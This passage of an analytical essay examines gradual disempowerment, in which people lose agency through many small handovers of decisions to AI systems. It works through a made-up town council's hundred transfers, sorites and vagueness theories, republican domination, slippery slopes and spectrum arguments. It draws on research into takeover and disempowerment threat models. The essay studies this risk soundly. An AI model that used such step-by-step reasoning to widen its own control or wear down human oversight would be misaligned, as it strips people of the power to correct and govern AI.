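# Evaluating gradual loss of human agency when each individual step seems acceptable

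## How acceptable steps could add up to an unacceptable loss

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human agency through many small handovers of decisions to AI systems, without any sudden seizure of power. Human agency here means people's power to decide what happens to them and their society, and to have those decisions take effect. Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI has imagined a faster loss, in which one system, or several acting together, outmanoeuvres people and takes control. Gradual disempowerment could instead happen as a firm lets a program screen its job applicants, a ministry lets one draft the budget, and a family lets one run the household accounts, each for a decent reason. After enough such handovers, people may have almost no say over their own affairs, and no one will be able to identify when they lost it.

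How to judge a gradual loss of agency is a separate question from whether it will happen, and an awkward one. People normally judge a handover by comparing the state just before it with the state just after. This is *stepwise evaluation*, in which each handover is a *step* and the whole run of steps from the first state to the last is a *series*. If every step passes the test, the series seems to pass too. Yet the last state can look plainly worse than the first, and then something in the reasoning has gone wrong. Philosophers have discussed puzzles with this structure since antiquity, often using grains of sand as the example.

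### What it means to lose agency

The definition of agency has two parts, making decisions and having them take effect, and people can lose either. A parliament loses the second if nobody carries out what it votes for. A manager who signs off on every payment the software proposes still releases the money, but no longer decides where it goes.

Handing over a decision does not always reduce agency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but can still go wherever they want. The paper also does not count deference as disempowerment in itself, since children reasonably defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to follow someone else's lead. It instead measures "situational disempowerment", which a person suffers to the extent that their beliefs about reality are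 inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This is narrower than a loss of agency as defined above, because a prisoner can be empowered in the situational sense by seeing the prison accurately and acting on their own values inside it. An evaluation of a whole society also needs to consider the external limits on what people can do.

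In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three things that "disempowerment" can mean. He defines them using two notions of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Power-over need not disempower anyone. For example, a good basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. *Domination* is illegitimate power-over. *Incapacitation* is the loss of one especially important kind of power-to, the capacity to build a flourishing day-to-day life, including food, shelter and friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether people used to exert that influence through elections or through the whims of a dictator.

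Domination and power-to differ in a way that matters for any series of handovers. Domination always has a loser, the person dominated, but someone can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich while the patients gain as well. So the fact that AI systems are becoming more capable does not by itself show that people are becoming less so. That conclusion needs a further fact, such as that the systems take up resources people needed or reshape the world in ways that leave people fewer options. Bales's main subject is takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. In two footnotes, Bales allows that many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming at it, but leaves that possibility for another paper.

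*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) distinguishes relative from absolute loss, which fits Bales's categories of disenfranchisement and incapacitation fairly well. In a relative loss, people are rich but have little influence, so they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. In an absolute loss, their basic needs also go unmet, so they are both. An absolute loss is easy to recognise as bad, but a relative loss is harder to evaluate because incomes and services may improve at every step while influence declines.

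### Why the loss might come in small steps

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they could not run without human participation. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and it has much less reason to do so if its revenue comes from taxes on AI profits. People influence these systems partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because the systems depend on their participation. Once machines do most jobs more competitively than people, that dependence disappears and the explicit controls weaken.

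Humans could lose agency this way without any system seeking power or anyone planning it. Decision-makers at every level face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist eventually lose their place to others who give in. The paper adds that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, that the result could be effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

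*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar path and carefully separates its steps. Institutions transfer consequential authority to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, and realistic means of restoring it disappear. The disempowerment is then permanent, possibly amid continued prosperity. Each step needs its own argument. Delegation alone is not enough to cause permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

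Some of the early handovers are already under way. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into the company's products in February 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, reported that the figure was 90% by October. This may not reduce the engineers' agency, since they still direct and review the work, and an author who dictates to a typist gives up nothing important. Choosing what research to do and how to do it matters more for agency. There the company estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding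 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put the share for February at under 1%.

A more familiar case from private life is Dots, the assistants OpenAI launched inside ChatGPT in September 2026, which can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a dot notices a price drop on a television the user recently bought, checks the shop's refund policy, and files the claim once the user approves. American subscribers can also approve purchases through a payment feature, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on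 Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). In both cases the user makes the final decision. But it is easy to imagine a user who waives approval for refunds, then for groceries, then for anything under $50, with a sensible reason each time.

None of this establishes that the series of steps will run to its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms proposed by Kulveit and colleagues and, in a related account, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It also points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Opinion among people who study AI risk is unsettled but not dismissive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on risks that included the delegation of key decisions to AI. One anonymous participant put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if things go on as they are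 and 5% with pragmatic countermeasures, because inexpensive controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. These are only one person's estimates, but they are enough to make the question of evaluation worth asking. That question doesn't require a forecast anyway, since we can ask how to judge a series of steps before knowing whether anyone will complete it.

### A council and its hundred transfers

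A made-up case with simple numbers makes the structure easier to see. A town council decides 100 kinds of matter: parking, school meals, building permits, the library's opening hours and so on. It passes them one at a time to an AI system that handles each more cheaply and more competently than the council did. Every transfer gains the town 1 unit of value. Every transfer also takes something from the townspeople's agency, since they can vote out a councillor but have no such hold on the system. After *n* transfers the total loss of agency is *n*²/50, on the same scale as the gains. The net value of the town's position, compared with the start, is therefore

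*V*(*n*) = *n* − *n*²/50.

| Transfers so far | Total gain | Total loss of agency | Net value | Change made by the latest transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.98 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | +0.02 |
| 26 | 26 | 13.52 | 12.48 | −0.02 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 75 | 75 | 112.5 | −37.5 | −1.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 | −2.98 |

The town does best by stopping at 25 transfers. The 26th is the first to do net harm, and it lowers the town's total by only 0.02 units. Each later transfer makes the town's position worse, but the town stays better off than it was at the start until the 50th, when it is back where it began. After 40 transfers, it is 8 units above its starting point and 4.5 below its best position. After 100, its net loss equals the amount the transfers gained in services.

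One way to explain why the loss grows with the square of the number of matters transferred is that each matter removes 0.02 units of agency, and each *pair* of transferred matters removes a further 0.04. A council that has given up building permits can still influence where people live through bus routes and school places. Once those have gone as well, the townspeople have lost three ways to influence where people live, and also the ability to make up for the loss of one with another. With *n* matters transferred there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the two kinds of loss add up to exactly *n*²/50. At the end there are 4,950 pairs, which account for 198 of the 200 units lost.

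The numbers are assumed, since nobody has measured agency in units. The formula also treats all matters alike, whereas a real council that gave away its budget first would lose a great deal at once. The series turns bad because the loss per step starts below the gain and later exceeds it. If every transfer removed half a unit of agency, the series would never turn bad, and if every transfer removed two units, even the first step would be a mistake.

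### Why no run of good steps can end badly

Suppose the council reports that it checked all 100 transfers and that none made the town worse off. Given the final figure of −100, the report must be false, and the proof is short. The change made by a step is the value of the state after it minus the value of the state before it. Add up all the changes:

[*V*(1) − *V*(0)] + [*V*(2) − *V*(1)] + … + [*V*(100) − *V*(99)] = *V*(100) − *V*(0).

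Every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and leave only the value of the whole change. If no step is for the worse, all the brackets are zero or more, so their sum cannot be negative. On a single scale, then, the whole change cannot be for the worse unless some step is. The proof does not depend on the formula *n*²/50, so it holds for any other curve, including one that rises and falls several times.

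The pair costs above are part of the individual steps, so they don't show that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. When the council makes its 80th transfer, the newly transferred matter forms a pair with each of the 79 transferred earlier, so the step reduces agency by 3.18 and brings a benefit of 1, for a net change of −2.18. A correct stepwise evaluation includes these pair costs. If the council instead judges each transfer as though the other 99 matters were still in its own hands, every transfer looks like a gain of 0.98 and the whole series like a gain of 98, when the town has suffered a net loss of 100.

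The proof establishes that some step makes things worse, but that step may be too small for anyone to detect. At least one step must be as bad as the average, so if a loss of 100 units is spread over 100 steps, at least one step loses 1 unit or more. (In the council's case, each of the last 50 does.) If the same loss is spread over 10,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum for the worst step drops to a hundredth of a unit.

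The argument also works if we can only rank states, without assigning them numbers. The ranking must be *transitive*, meaning that if one state is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third, and likewise for "at least as good as". Then, if the state after each transfer is at least as good as the state before, the last state is at least as good as the first. Numerical values are always ordered transitively, which is why assigning one to every state settles the matter so quickly.

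### What "acceptable" has to mean

The proof applies to steps that are *not for the worse*, all things considered. People who call a step acceptable often mean something weaker, and the proof does not extend to a series of steps that are acceptable only in a weaker sense.

People who call a step acceptable may mean that its cost is tolerable. If the council approves any transfer whose net cost is below 3 units, all hundred transfers pass, since the worst costs 2.98, and the town still ends at −100. They may instead mean that nobody can notice the difference. If the townspeople can't notice changes smaller than 3 units, they miss every step, even though the first and last states differ by more than thirty times that amount.

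Or they may mean that the step is permitted, because the council has the legal power to make each transfer, follows its own procedures and wrongs nobody. Permission is not a quantity that can be summed, so whether a hundred permitted acts can make up something impermissible is a question about rules and rights.

Agreement to each step also doesn't add up to agreement to the whole. A councillor who votes for the 60th transfer compares a town with 59 transferred matters to a town with 60, and she may never have voted on whether to go from none to all hundred. Agreement is also a doubtful sign that a step is an improvement. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, and found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate,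 those with moderate or severe potential received higher approval than average. Some users who had sent messages the AI wrote for them later regretted it, one remarking that "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured potential for disempowerment, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, so it cannot show how often an approved step leaves someone worse off. It does give a reason not to treat approval as proof that a step did no harm. Sharma and colleagues expect the effects to compound. A single instance may look harmless, but people who repeatedly act on distorted beliefs or values that aren't their own may end up in circumstances they would never have chosen.

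### The ways out

Someone who believes that all hundred transfers were acceptable and that the town ended up badly off has to give up some belief or show that the two claims are compatible. There are six possible ways to resolve the apparent conflict, and more than one may apply to the same series of transfers.

- A step is worse than it looks. The council overlooked the pair costs, or costs too small to see, and a more careful judgment would have stopped it at the 26th transfer. On this diagnosis there is nothing wrong with stepwise evaluation except that people do it badly.

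- "Acceptable" meant only tolerable, unnoticeable, permitted or agreed to. Then both claims can be true together. What the council lacked was a reason to think that steps of this kind lead anywhere good.

- The judge's scale has moved. By the 80th transfer the councillors have grown used to a town that runs itself, and they put a lower price on agency than they did at the start. Each verdict may be correct by the standards of its day. But the value of a state when it is the "after" of one step is no longer its value when it is the "before" of the next, so the terms in the sum stop cancelling and the total means nothing.

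- "Better than" does not chain. Each state really is better than the one before, and the last really is worse than the first. This denies that the states have values on a single scale at all. It sounds like a contradiction, and some philosophers nonetheless accept it.

- The end state is not bad after all. Perhaps the townspeople are content to be governed well and have lost nothing they had reason to keep. Bales, too, leaves open whether some disempowerment might be desirable, and observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

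- The boundary is vague. The council's formula picks out the 26th transfer to the second decimal place. A real council has no formula. It has a town that clearly governs itself at one end, a town that clearly does not at the other, and in between a long stretch of transfers none of which seems able to make the difference.

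## Where human control ends: vague boundaries and the sorites

Before the council has transferred anything, it is in control of the town. Transferring parking permits surely can't end that, and if the council is still in control afterwards, transferring the library's opening hours can't end it either. Someone who wanted to defend all hundred transfers could carry on like this to the last one. Written out in full, the argument has 102 lines:

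- (1) After 0 transfers, the council is in control.
- (2) If the council is in control after 0 transfers, it is in control after 1.
- (3) If the council is in control after 1 transfer, it is in control after 2.
- …
- (101) If the council is in control after 99 transfers, it is in control after 100.
- (102) Therefore, after 100 transfers, the council is in control.

Line 1 is true, and line 102 is false, because a council with nothing left to decide is not in control. Lines 2 to 101 are all instances of the *tolerance premise*, the claim that one more transfer can never turn a council that is in control into one that isn't. The argument uses only one simple rule, which is to infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q".

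This is a *sorites argument*, which moves by tiny steps from a clear case of a vague term to an absurd application of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, it is usually credited to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap. The entry quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on everyday versions, in which it never matters whether you do an unwelcome task today or tomorrow, and a dieter never cares about one chocolate's effect on their weight.

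The argument works equally well in reverse. After 100 transfers the council is not in control, and handing back a single matter can't put a powerless council in charge, so the council was not in control even at the start. Since the same reasoning leads to both the conclusion that the council always keeps control and the conclusion that it never had any, it can't establish either.

So the tolerance premise is false. But Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, points out that rejecting it doesn't solve the puzzle, because nobody can say which of its instances fails. We also need to know why the premise appealed to us, what happens to borderline cases, and whether we can keep any part of the idea that two nearly identical things deserve the same description.

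The tolerance premise is tempting only when the steps are small. Weatherson, in *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, gives the example of an academic who has "few children". The phrase is vague, but nobody feels compelled to agree that if one child is few then two are, and if two then three, because each extra child is an obvious difference. Likewise, a council that transfers its whole budget, or the power to appoint the people who supervise the AI system, can't appeal to the premise, because there is no reason to think a transfer of that size makes no difference.

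### What being in control involves

The idea of being "in control" is itself hard to apply, though the argument treats it as clear except at its limit. A planning officer who signs every building permit the AI system recommends, without reading any of them, no longer decides anything in practice, like the manager who signs off on every payment. Whether she has lost control or only neglected it depends on whether she could still use it if she tried. If she gets ten files a day, she could start reading them tomorrow, but if she gets 400 in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each and can't check them even if she wants to.

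A council that could take its powers back but never does is a harder case. Republican political theory, which dates back to ancient Rome and contrasts freedom with having a master, gives a reason to count the unused power. Bales used "domination" for illegitimate power over others. Philip Pettit, one of the main defenders of republican theory, uses it in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (2002) for subjection to another's *arbitrary* power of interference. Power is arbitrary in this sense when nothing forces its holder to track the interests that the subject avows or would readily avow. The standard example is a kindly master who lets his slave do as he likes. The slave is still a slave because he needs the master's permission. If a master who never interferes is still a master, then a council that never uses its power to cancel the transfers still has some control.

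But it has that control only if the power is real. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to interfere. By the same reasoning, a council can't cancel its contract if it has forgotten the cancellation clause or no longer employs anybody able to run the services.

Now suppose that the council can't take anything back, and that the system runs the town exactly as the townspeople wish. The townspeople are then in the position of the kindly master's slave. Pettit considers people less free under domination without interference than under interference without domination. His model for the latter is a fair system of law, whose makers have to track the common interests of the people living under it. By this ranking, the townspeople would be freer under a system that often overrules them, but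 that they can hold to their common interests, than under one that does whatever they wish but that nobody can constrain. Their contentment doesn't show that they are free, because on Pettit's account people can be dominated without knowing it. The account does require a dominating agent that is aware of its power. If an AI system isn't such an agent, the town's master may be the company that operates the system, or the town may have no master and still have stopped governing itself.

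Republican theory clarifies the idea of control but doesn't give it a sharp boundary. Domination comes in degrees, depending on how easily the powerful party can interfere, how arbitrary its power is, and how many choices are exposed to it. Pettit's test for adequate security is whether people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This test also has borderline cases.

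The philosopher Robert Nozick built a whole series out of this material. Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, asks readers to imagine themselves as the slave in nine cases:

1. A brutal master has the slave completely at his mercy.
2. The master beats the slave only for breaking stated rules.
3. He divides things among a group of slaves by need and merit.
4. He requires only three days' work a week.
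5. He lets the slaves work for wages wherever they like, as long as they send him three-sevenths of what they earn. He can still change that share, recall them in an emergency, and forbid dangerous pastimes.
6. He lets all 10,000 of his slaves except you vote on how much to take from everyone and what to forbid.
7. You may join their discussions, but not vote.
8. They will count your vote if they split 5,000 to 5,000, which has never happened.
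9. They count your vote along with theirs.

Nozick then asks which transition "made it no longer the tale of a slave". Long (2008), in *A Heap of Slavery*, argues that the tale is more than the sorites it resembles. Each added grain makes a pile a little more like a heap, but on this reading no stage of the tale is any closer to freedom than the last, because the slave gets better treatment and slavery does not depend on treatment.

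That seems right about some of the transitions and wrong about others. A master who is merely in a better mood has as much power as before. But if the stated rules in case 2 really bind him, his power has become less arbitrary, and by case 9 you have the same vote as everybody else. The remaining objection to case 9 is to the range of the majority's power, since it can decide so much about each person's life. A constitution could narrow that range.

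The tale, read backwards from case 9, describes how people could lose control while keeping its outward forms. At first the council's votes decide matters. Later they count only when the system rates two plans as equally good, then the council may only comment, and finally it has no part in the decision. Nozick remarks that a master might let his slave settle any question to which the master was absolutely indifferent. A council that only broke ties might likewise vote every week without ever changing the outcome where the system ranked one plan above another.

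The tale also complicates the town's starting point, because each resident had one vote among thousands and almost never decided anything alone. The transfers take away the residents' collective ability to remove the people who ran the town.

### What the theories of vagueness imply for the council

*Epistemicists*, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location nobody can know. On this view, exactly one of lines 2 to 101 is false, and one particular transfer ends the council's control. We can't identify that transfer because our knowledge of such matters is inexact. We can know that a council is in control only if it would still be in control after one more transfer, so we can't know that it is in control just before the transfer that ends its control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even proponents grant that the view is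 intuitively implausible. It preserves ordinary logic, but it requires that our use of the word somehow fixes a precise boundary.

A hidden line makes a difference to what the council should do. Suppose that crossing it costs the town 200 units, that every transfer brings a gain of 1, and that the line is equally likely to lie at any of the 100 transfers. The expected loss from a transfer is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability:

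200 × 1/100 = 2.

Each transfer therefore has an expected value of 1 − 2 = −1, and the whole series has an expected value of −100. Even if the council is justifiably 99% sure that a given transfer is harmless, the transfer is not worth making. The mistake is to treat the remaining 1% as zero in each of the hundred transfers. If the loss from crossing the line were less than 100, every transfer would be worth making, and so would the whole series.

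Even if the council has made 50 transfers and nothing terrible has happened, the next transfer is no safer. If the council knew that it hadn't crossed the line, the line would have to be among the remaining 50, so the chance of crossing it at the next transfer would be 1 in 50 and the expected loss would be 4 instead of 2. If the council can't tell whether it has crossed the line, the absence of any sign is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 1 in 100.

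The equal chances are only an assumption. If the council were certain that the line lay somewhere from the 31st transfer to the 70th, it could make the first 30 safely and gain 30 units. Each of the next 40 would carry an expected loss of 5, so it should stop at 30. Oddly, a council that had already made 70 transfers would have no reason not to make the other 30, since it would already have lost control and would gain 1 unit from each.

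Attaching such a large loss to the boundary of a word is problematic. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, uses the term *hypersensitivity* for cases where a slight difference of one sort makes a radical difference of another, such as deserving hell instead of heaven because of one additional mild obscenity. It would be just as strange if a town lost 200 units of value because one more transfer took it past the point where English speakers stop using the phrase "in control". The phrase only describes what people can do, which is what matters to the town. But the calculation does apply to unknown thresholds in what people can do. At some transfer the last employee who knows how to run the water supply may leave, or the residents may lose the votes they need to cancel the contract. The council may not know which transfer that is, but an expected loss of 2 is reason enough to decline a gain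 of 1, whichever theory of vagueness is true.

*Supervaluationists* deny that there is a hidden fact about where control ends. The way we use the word "control" allows several equally acceptable precise definitions. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise borderline. Suppose there are 40 acceptable definitions, each ending control at a different transfer from the 31st to the 70th. After 30 transfers the council is definitely in control, and after 70 it definitely isn't. After 50 it has lost control on 20 of the 40 definitions, so this case is borderline. That proportion isn't a probability, because there is no hidden fact for the council to be unsure about.

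On each of the 40 ways of drawing the boundary, exactly one transfer ends control, so it is definitely true that *some* transfer does. But no particular transfer does so on all 40, so it is not definitely true of any one of them. Jones illustrates this in *On Supervaluations, Meaning and Consequence* with a row of perhaps 500 tiles running from scarlet to yellow, in which neighbours look exactly alike. No tile is definitely the last red one, and we wrongly infer that there is no last red tile. The council makes the same mistake if it argues that, because no transfer definitely ended its control, it never lost control.

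Critics object that a claim that something exists should be true only if at least one specific example of it is true. They also object that the theory replaces one suspiciously sharp line with two. It is hard to believe that control ends exactly at the 47th transfer, and not much easier to believe that the borderline cases begin exactly at the 31st.

*Degree theorists* hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose "the council is in control" is true to degree 1 before the first transfer and loses 0.01 with each transfer until it reaches 0. On a standard version of the theory, a conditional whose second half is less true than its first falls short of full truth by the difference, so every conditional in the argument is true to degree 0.99. We accept each one because 0.99 is close to 1, but the shortfalls add up over 100 conditionals, and the conclusion is wholly false.

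This fits how many people would describe a gradual loss, but it isn't clear where the numbers come from or whether all cases fall in a single order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where we may be unable to say which is redder. Similarly, it is hard to compare a town that sets its own budget but not its school policy with one that does the reverse.

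The disagreement among these theories doesn't change the council's total, which is −100 on all three. An epistemicist gives each transfer a 1% chance of losing 200 units, which is an expected loss of 2. A degree theorist who values control in proportion to its degree counts a certain loss of 1% of 200, also 2, for each transfer. Since each transfer gains only 1 unit, both count a net loss of 1 per transfer and 100 over the whole series. A supervaluationist can't assign the loss to any one transfer, but on every acceptable way of making the term precise, the completed series gains 100 units and loses 200.

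Unlike degree theorists, *contextualists* say the next transfer always looks harmless because the boundary of a vague term shifts with the situation in which people use it. When we compare two neighbouring states, we treat them alike, so the boundary never seems to lie between them. Some critics reply that this explains how we behave as we move along a series but doesn't solve the logical puzzle. The council's concern, though, is the behaviour. Councillors who only ever compare the town after 59 transfers with the town after 60 will always describe both the same way, while a visitor who sees only the town after 60 might say straight away that it doesn't govern itself.

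### Whether the question is empty

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that some questions of this kind are empty, meaning that we can know everything about a situation and still have no answer. As Pummer explains the idea, whether some sand is a heap just consists in facts about the grains, such as how many there are. Once we know those facts, "heap" and "not a heap" are two ways of describing the same outcome. Whether a country is still the same country after its borders and government change is probably a similar question.

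The reply is less convincing for other subjects. When an anaesthetist puts a patient under very gradually, it may be hard to say when the patient stops being conscious, but it seems that at each moment either there is something it is like to be that patient or there isn't, and that these are different possibilities. Parfit also imagined a scientist who can flip any number of switches, each of which makes a man slightly less like himself and slightly more like somebody else. In Pummer's retelling, the man is Derek, there are a hundred switches, and once all of them are flipped the resulting person is Greta. Parfit was willing to say that in the middle cases, whether Derek has survived is an empty question. Many people find that absurd, particularly when they imagine being Derek.

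Control over a town seems much more like being a heap. It consists in who makes which decisions, whether officials carry them out, what the council knows, and what it could change if it tried. If someone knew all of that about the town after 50 transfers and still wondered whether the council was in control, there would be no further fact for them to discover. There is no inner state of being in control that might end unnoticed between one transfer and the next, as consciousness might.

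But the reply doesn't settle the problem, partly because some of the facts that make up control have definite answers. Either the council can legally cancel the contract or it can't, and either someone on its staff has the password or nobody does. If one of these facts changes at the 47th transfer, the council misses something important by treating the whole matter as a question of how to describe the situation.

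The other limit is that even if the question of control is empty, not every question about the town is. Parfit observed that we may draw a line through the unclear cases, but "since our choice was arbitrary, it cannot justify any claim about what matters." The same applies to a council that draws its line at the 99th transfer and declares itself in control up to that point. Whether the residents are worse off than before is still a real question. Pummer argues that "better" and "not better" are different ways for things to be, rather than two descriptions of the same way. Whether vagueness can still dissolve puzzles about trade-offs is a separate dispute.

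### Slopes that people actually slide down

People often call arguments of this kind slippery slopes, a term that covers two different complaints. The sorites is a *conceptual* slope, an argument that accepting one step logically commits us to accepting the last. Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments* reports wide agreement that such arguments are invalid, since a blurred boundary doesn't make the two ends equivalent. A *causal* slope is a prediction that taking one step will make the next more likely, whether or not logic requires it.

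In *Which slopes are slippery?*, Williams (1995) distinguishes two objections to a slippery slope. The "horrible result" objection is to what lies at the bottom, such as a resident's fear of a town that the council no longer runs. The "arbitrary result" objection is that any stopping place on the slope would be arbitrary, as when a resident complains that there is no principled reason to stop at 25 transfers instead of 26. The horrible result counts against the first transfer only if there is what Williams calls a natural progression from that transfer to the result, and the argument depends on what that progression is supposed to be.

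The law professor Eugene Volokh has described many such progressions. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), he uses "slippery slope" for any case where a decision you might like materially raises the probability that *others* will later make a decision you oppose. This can happen even when a sound distinction separates the two decisions, so the useful question is whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw the line there.

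In one of Volokh's examples, a majority reverses without anyone changing their mind. Half of the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%. The other half don't own guns and favour a ban by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 52.5% against it. The legislature then requires expensive safety training for new buyers, which many existing owners find reasonable, and over the years the share of owners falls to 40%. The split within each group is the same as before, but 53% of voters now support the ban. The council's transfers could have a similar effect. After each service goes to the AI system, fewer residents will have ever worked in it, and people with that experience may be the most likely to vote for taking it back.

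Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, consider the objection that we could take the good early steps and refuse the bad later ones. Volokh's example shows why that may not be possible, because a different majority makes the later choice. On the figures in the earlier table, the first transfer gains 0.98 units, and the completed series ends at −100. If making the first transfer raises the chance of completing the series, instead of stopping there, by one percentage point, it adds an expected loss of about 1.01. This loss outweighs the gain from the first transfer, even if no boundary is vague.

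Vagueness can help cause the slide. Jefferson describes experiments by Adam Corner and colleagues in which participants judged whether a region had enough animal species to deserve the status of an area of outstanding natural beauty. A significant number of those who had said no changed their minds after hearing that a region with a similar number had received the status. Courts do something similar when they treat a new case like a precedent and it then becomes a precedent for the next. The experiments used species counts, which are easy to compare, so they are only suggestive about moral and political judgments. But if a council classes its 40th transfer as "routine administration" because it resembles the 39th, the category may well have widened by the time the council considers the 41st.

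The two kinds of slope need different replies. A logician can refute the conceptual one, but *Living on a Slippery Slope* observes that people may slide in practice even when we have a good answer to the logical argument. Predictions of a slide need evidence about a mechanism, and they can be abused. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* points out that these predictions depend on our being bad at keeping to distinctions, and that we may be equally bad at telling good slope arguments from bad ones. A council that rejected every use of software because it might lead to the hundredth transfer would be failing to tell them apart.

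### What vagueness excuses

Because the boundary is vague, nobody can fairly demand that a critic of the hundred transfers name the one that ended the council's control, or reject the criticism because the critic can't. Reasonable people may also disagree about whether the council still controls the town after 50 transfers without any of them being confused. A council that decides to stop doesn't have to prove that its stopping point is the only correct one. Jefferson gives the example of speed limits, where 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as 30, and the choice among them doesn't matter as long as the limit is roughly right.

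A vague boundary doesn't excuse a transfer that is plainly large, or a failure to check whether a transfer removes something definite, such as the last person able to run a service. Uncertainty about where the boundary lies is also not a reason to continue, because in the calculation above that uncertainty made each transfer a bad bet.

The excuse also depends on how many of the steps a person took. A councillor who voted only for the 47th transfer can truthfully say that nobody can show her vote ended the town's control. A colleague who voted for all hundred transfers can say the same about each of his votes, but that doesn't excuse him, because he voted to cross the line wherever we draw it. If a hundred different councillors had each pushed through one transfer, we couldn't blame any of them on those grounds, even though the town would still have lost control.

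## Spectrum arguments and whether "better than" is transitive

Someone can defend the hundred transfers without relying on the vagueness of "control". A sorites argument needs the premise that one more transfer makes no difference. A *spectrum argument* starts from the stronger premise that each step is an improvement, because it gives up a little of one good for a lot of another. Yet the last state seems worse than the first. The council could have avoided its loss by stopping after 25 transfers, since the 26th did more harm than good. A spectrum argument has no such stopping point, because the gain seems to outweigh the loss at every step.

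### Milder pain that lasts longer

The best-known example is about pain. In *Rethinking the Good*, the philosopher Larry Temkin (2014) describes two questions he has asked audiences. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. The second is whether, in a very long life, it would be better to have 15 mosquito bites a month plus two years of excruciating torture, which a pill then makes you forget, or 16 bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked choose the shorter pain, and that over 95% choose the extra mosquito bite, however long the life. He bases these figures on his lectures and not on a survey, but few readers will find either answer strange.

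The two answers conflict. We can start with the two years of torture and repeatedly make the pain slightly milder and much longer, until it is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. The answer about slightly milder pains implies that every life in this series is worse than the one before, but the answer about mosquito bites implies that the last life is better than the first.

Temkin credits Stuart Rachels with the first argument of this kind against transitivity, though Rachels (1998) grants that the principle has great appeal. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes a series from Rachels in which each pain lasts 100 times as long as the one before, so one year of agony becomes 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, only doubles the duration at each step, and 25 doublings turn one year into about 33.5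 million. In the same kind of series for pleasure, one year of ecstasy is replaced by two years of slightly less intense pleasure, then four, and so on to 33.5 million years of mild pleasure. Each step seems to be for the better, but many people would still choose the year of ecstasy.

In *Reply to Persson* (2014), Temkin denies that these are sorites arguments in disguise. Some sorites series work because neighbours are hard to tell apart, but nobody overlooks the difference between one year and two. People also have a clear preference between neighbours in the pain series, whereas someone looking at two almost identical heaps has no reason to prefer either. (Nebel suspects that vagueness is to blame all the same.)

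### Agency traded for income and health

Now suppose the people of some country make all the decisions that shape their society. Call this State 100. They can move to State 99 by handing 1% of those decisions to AI systems in return for a 10% rise in everyone's income. Handing over another 1% gives everyone an extra year of healthy life. The two offers alternate until people reach State 1, where they make one decision in a hundred. By then they have made 99 trades, 50 for income and 49 for health. Their incomes are about 117 times as high as at the start (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117), and they can expect 49 more years of health.

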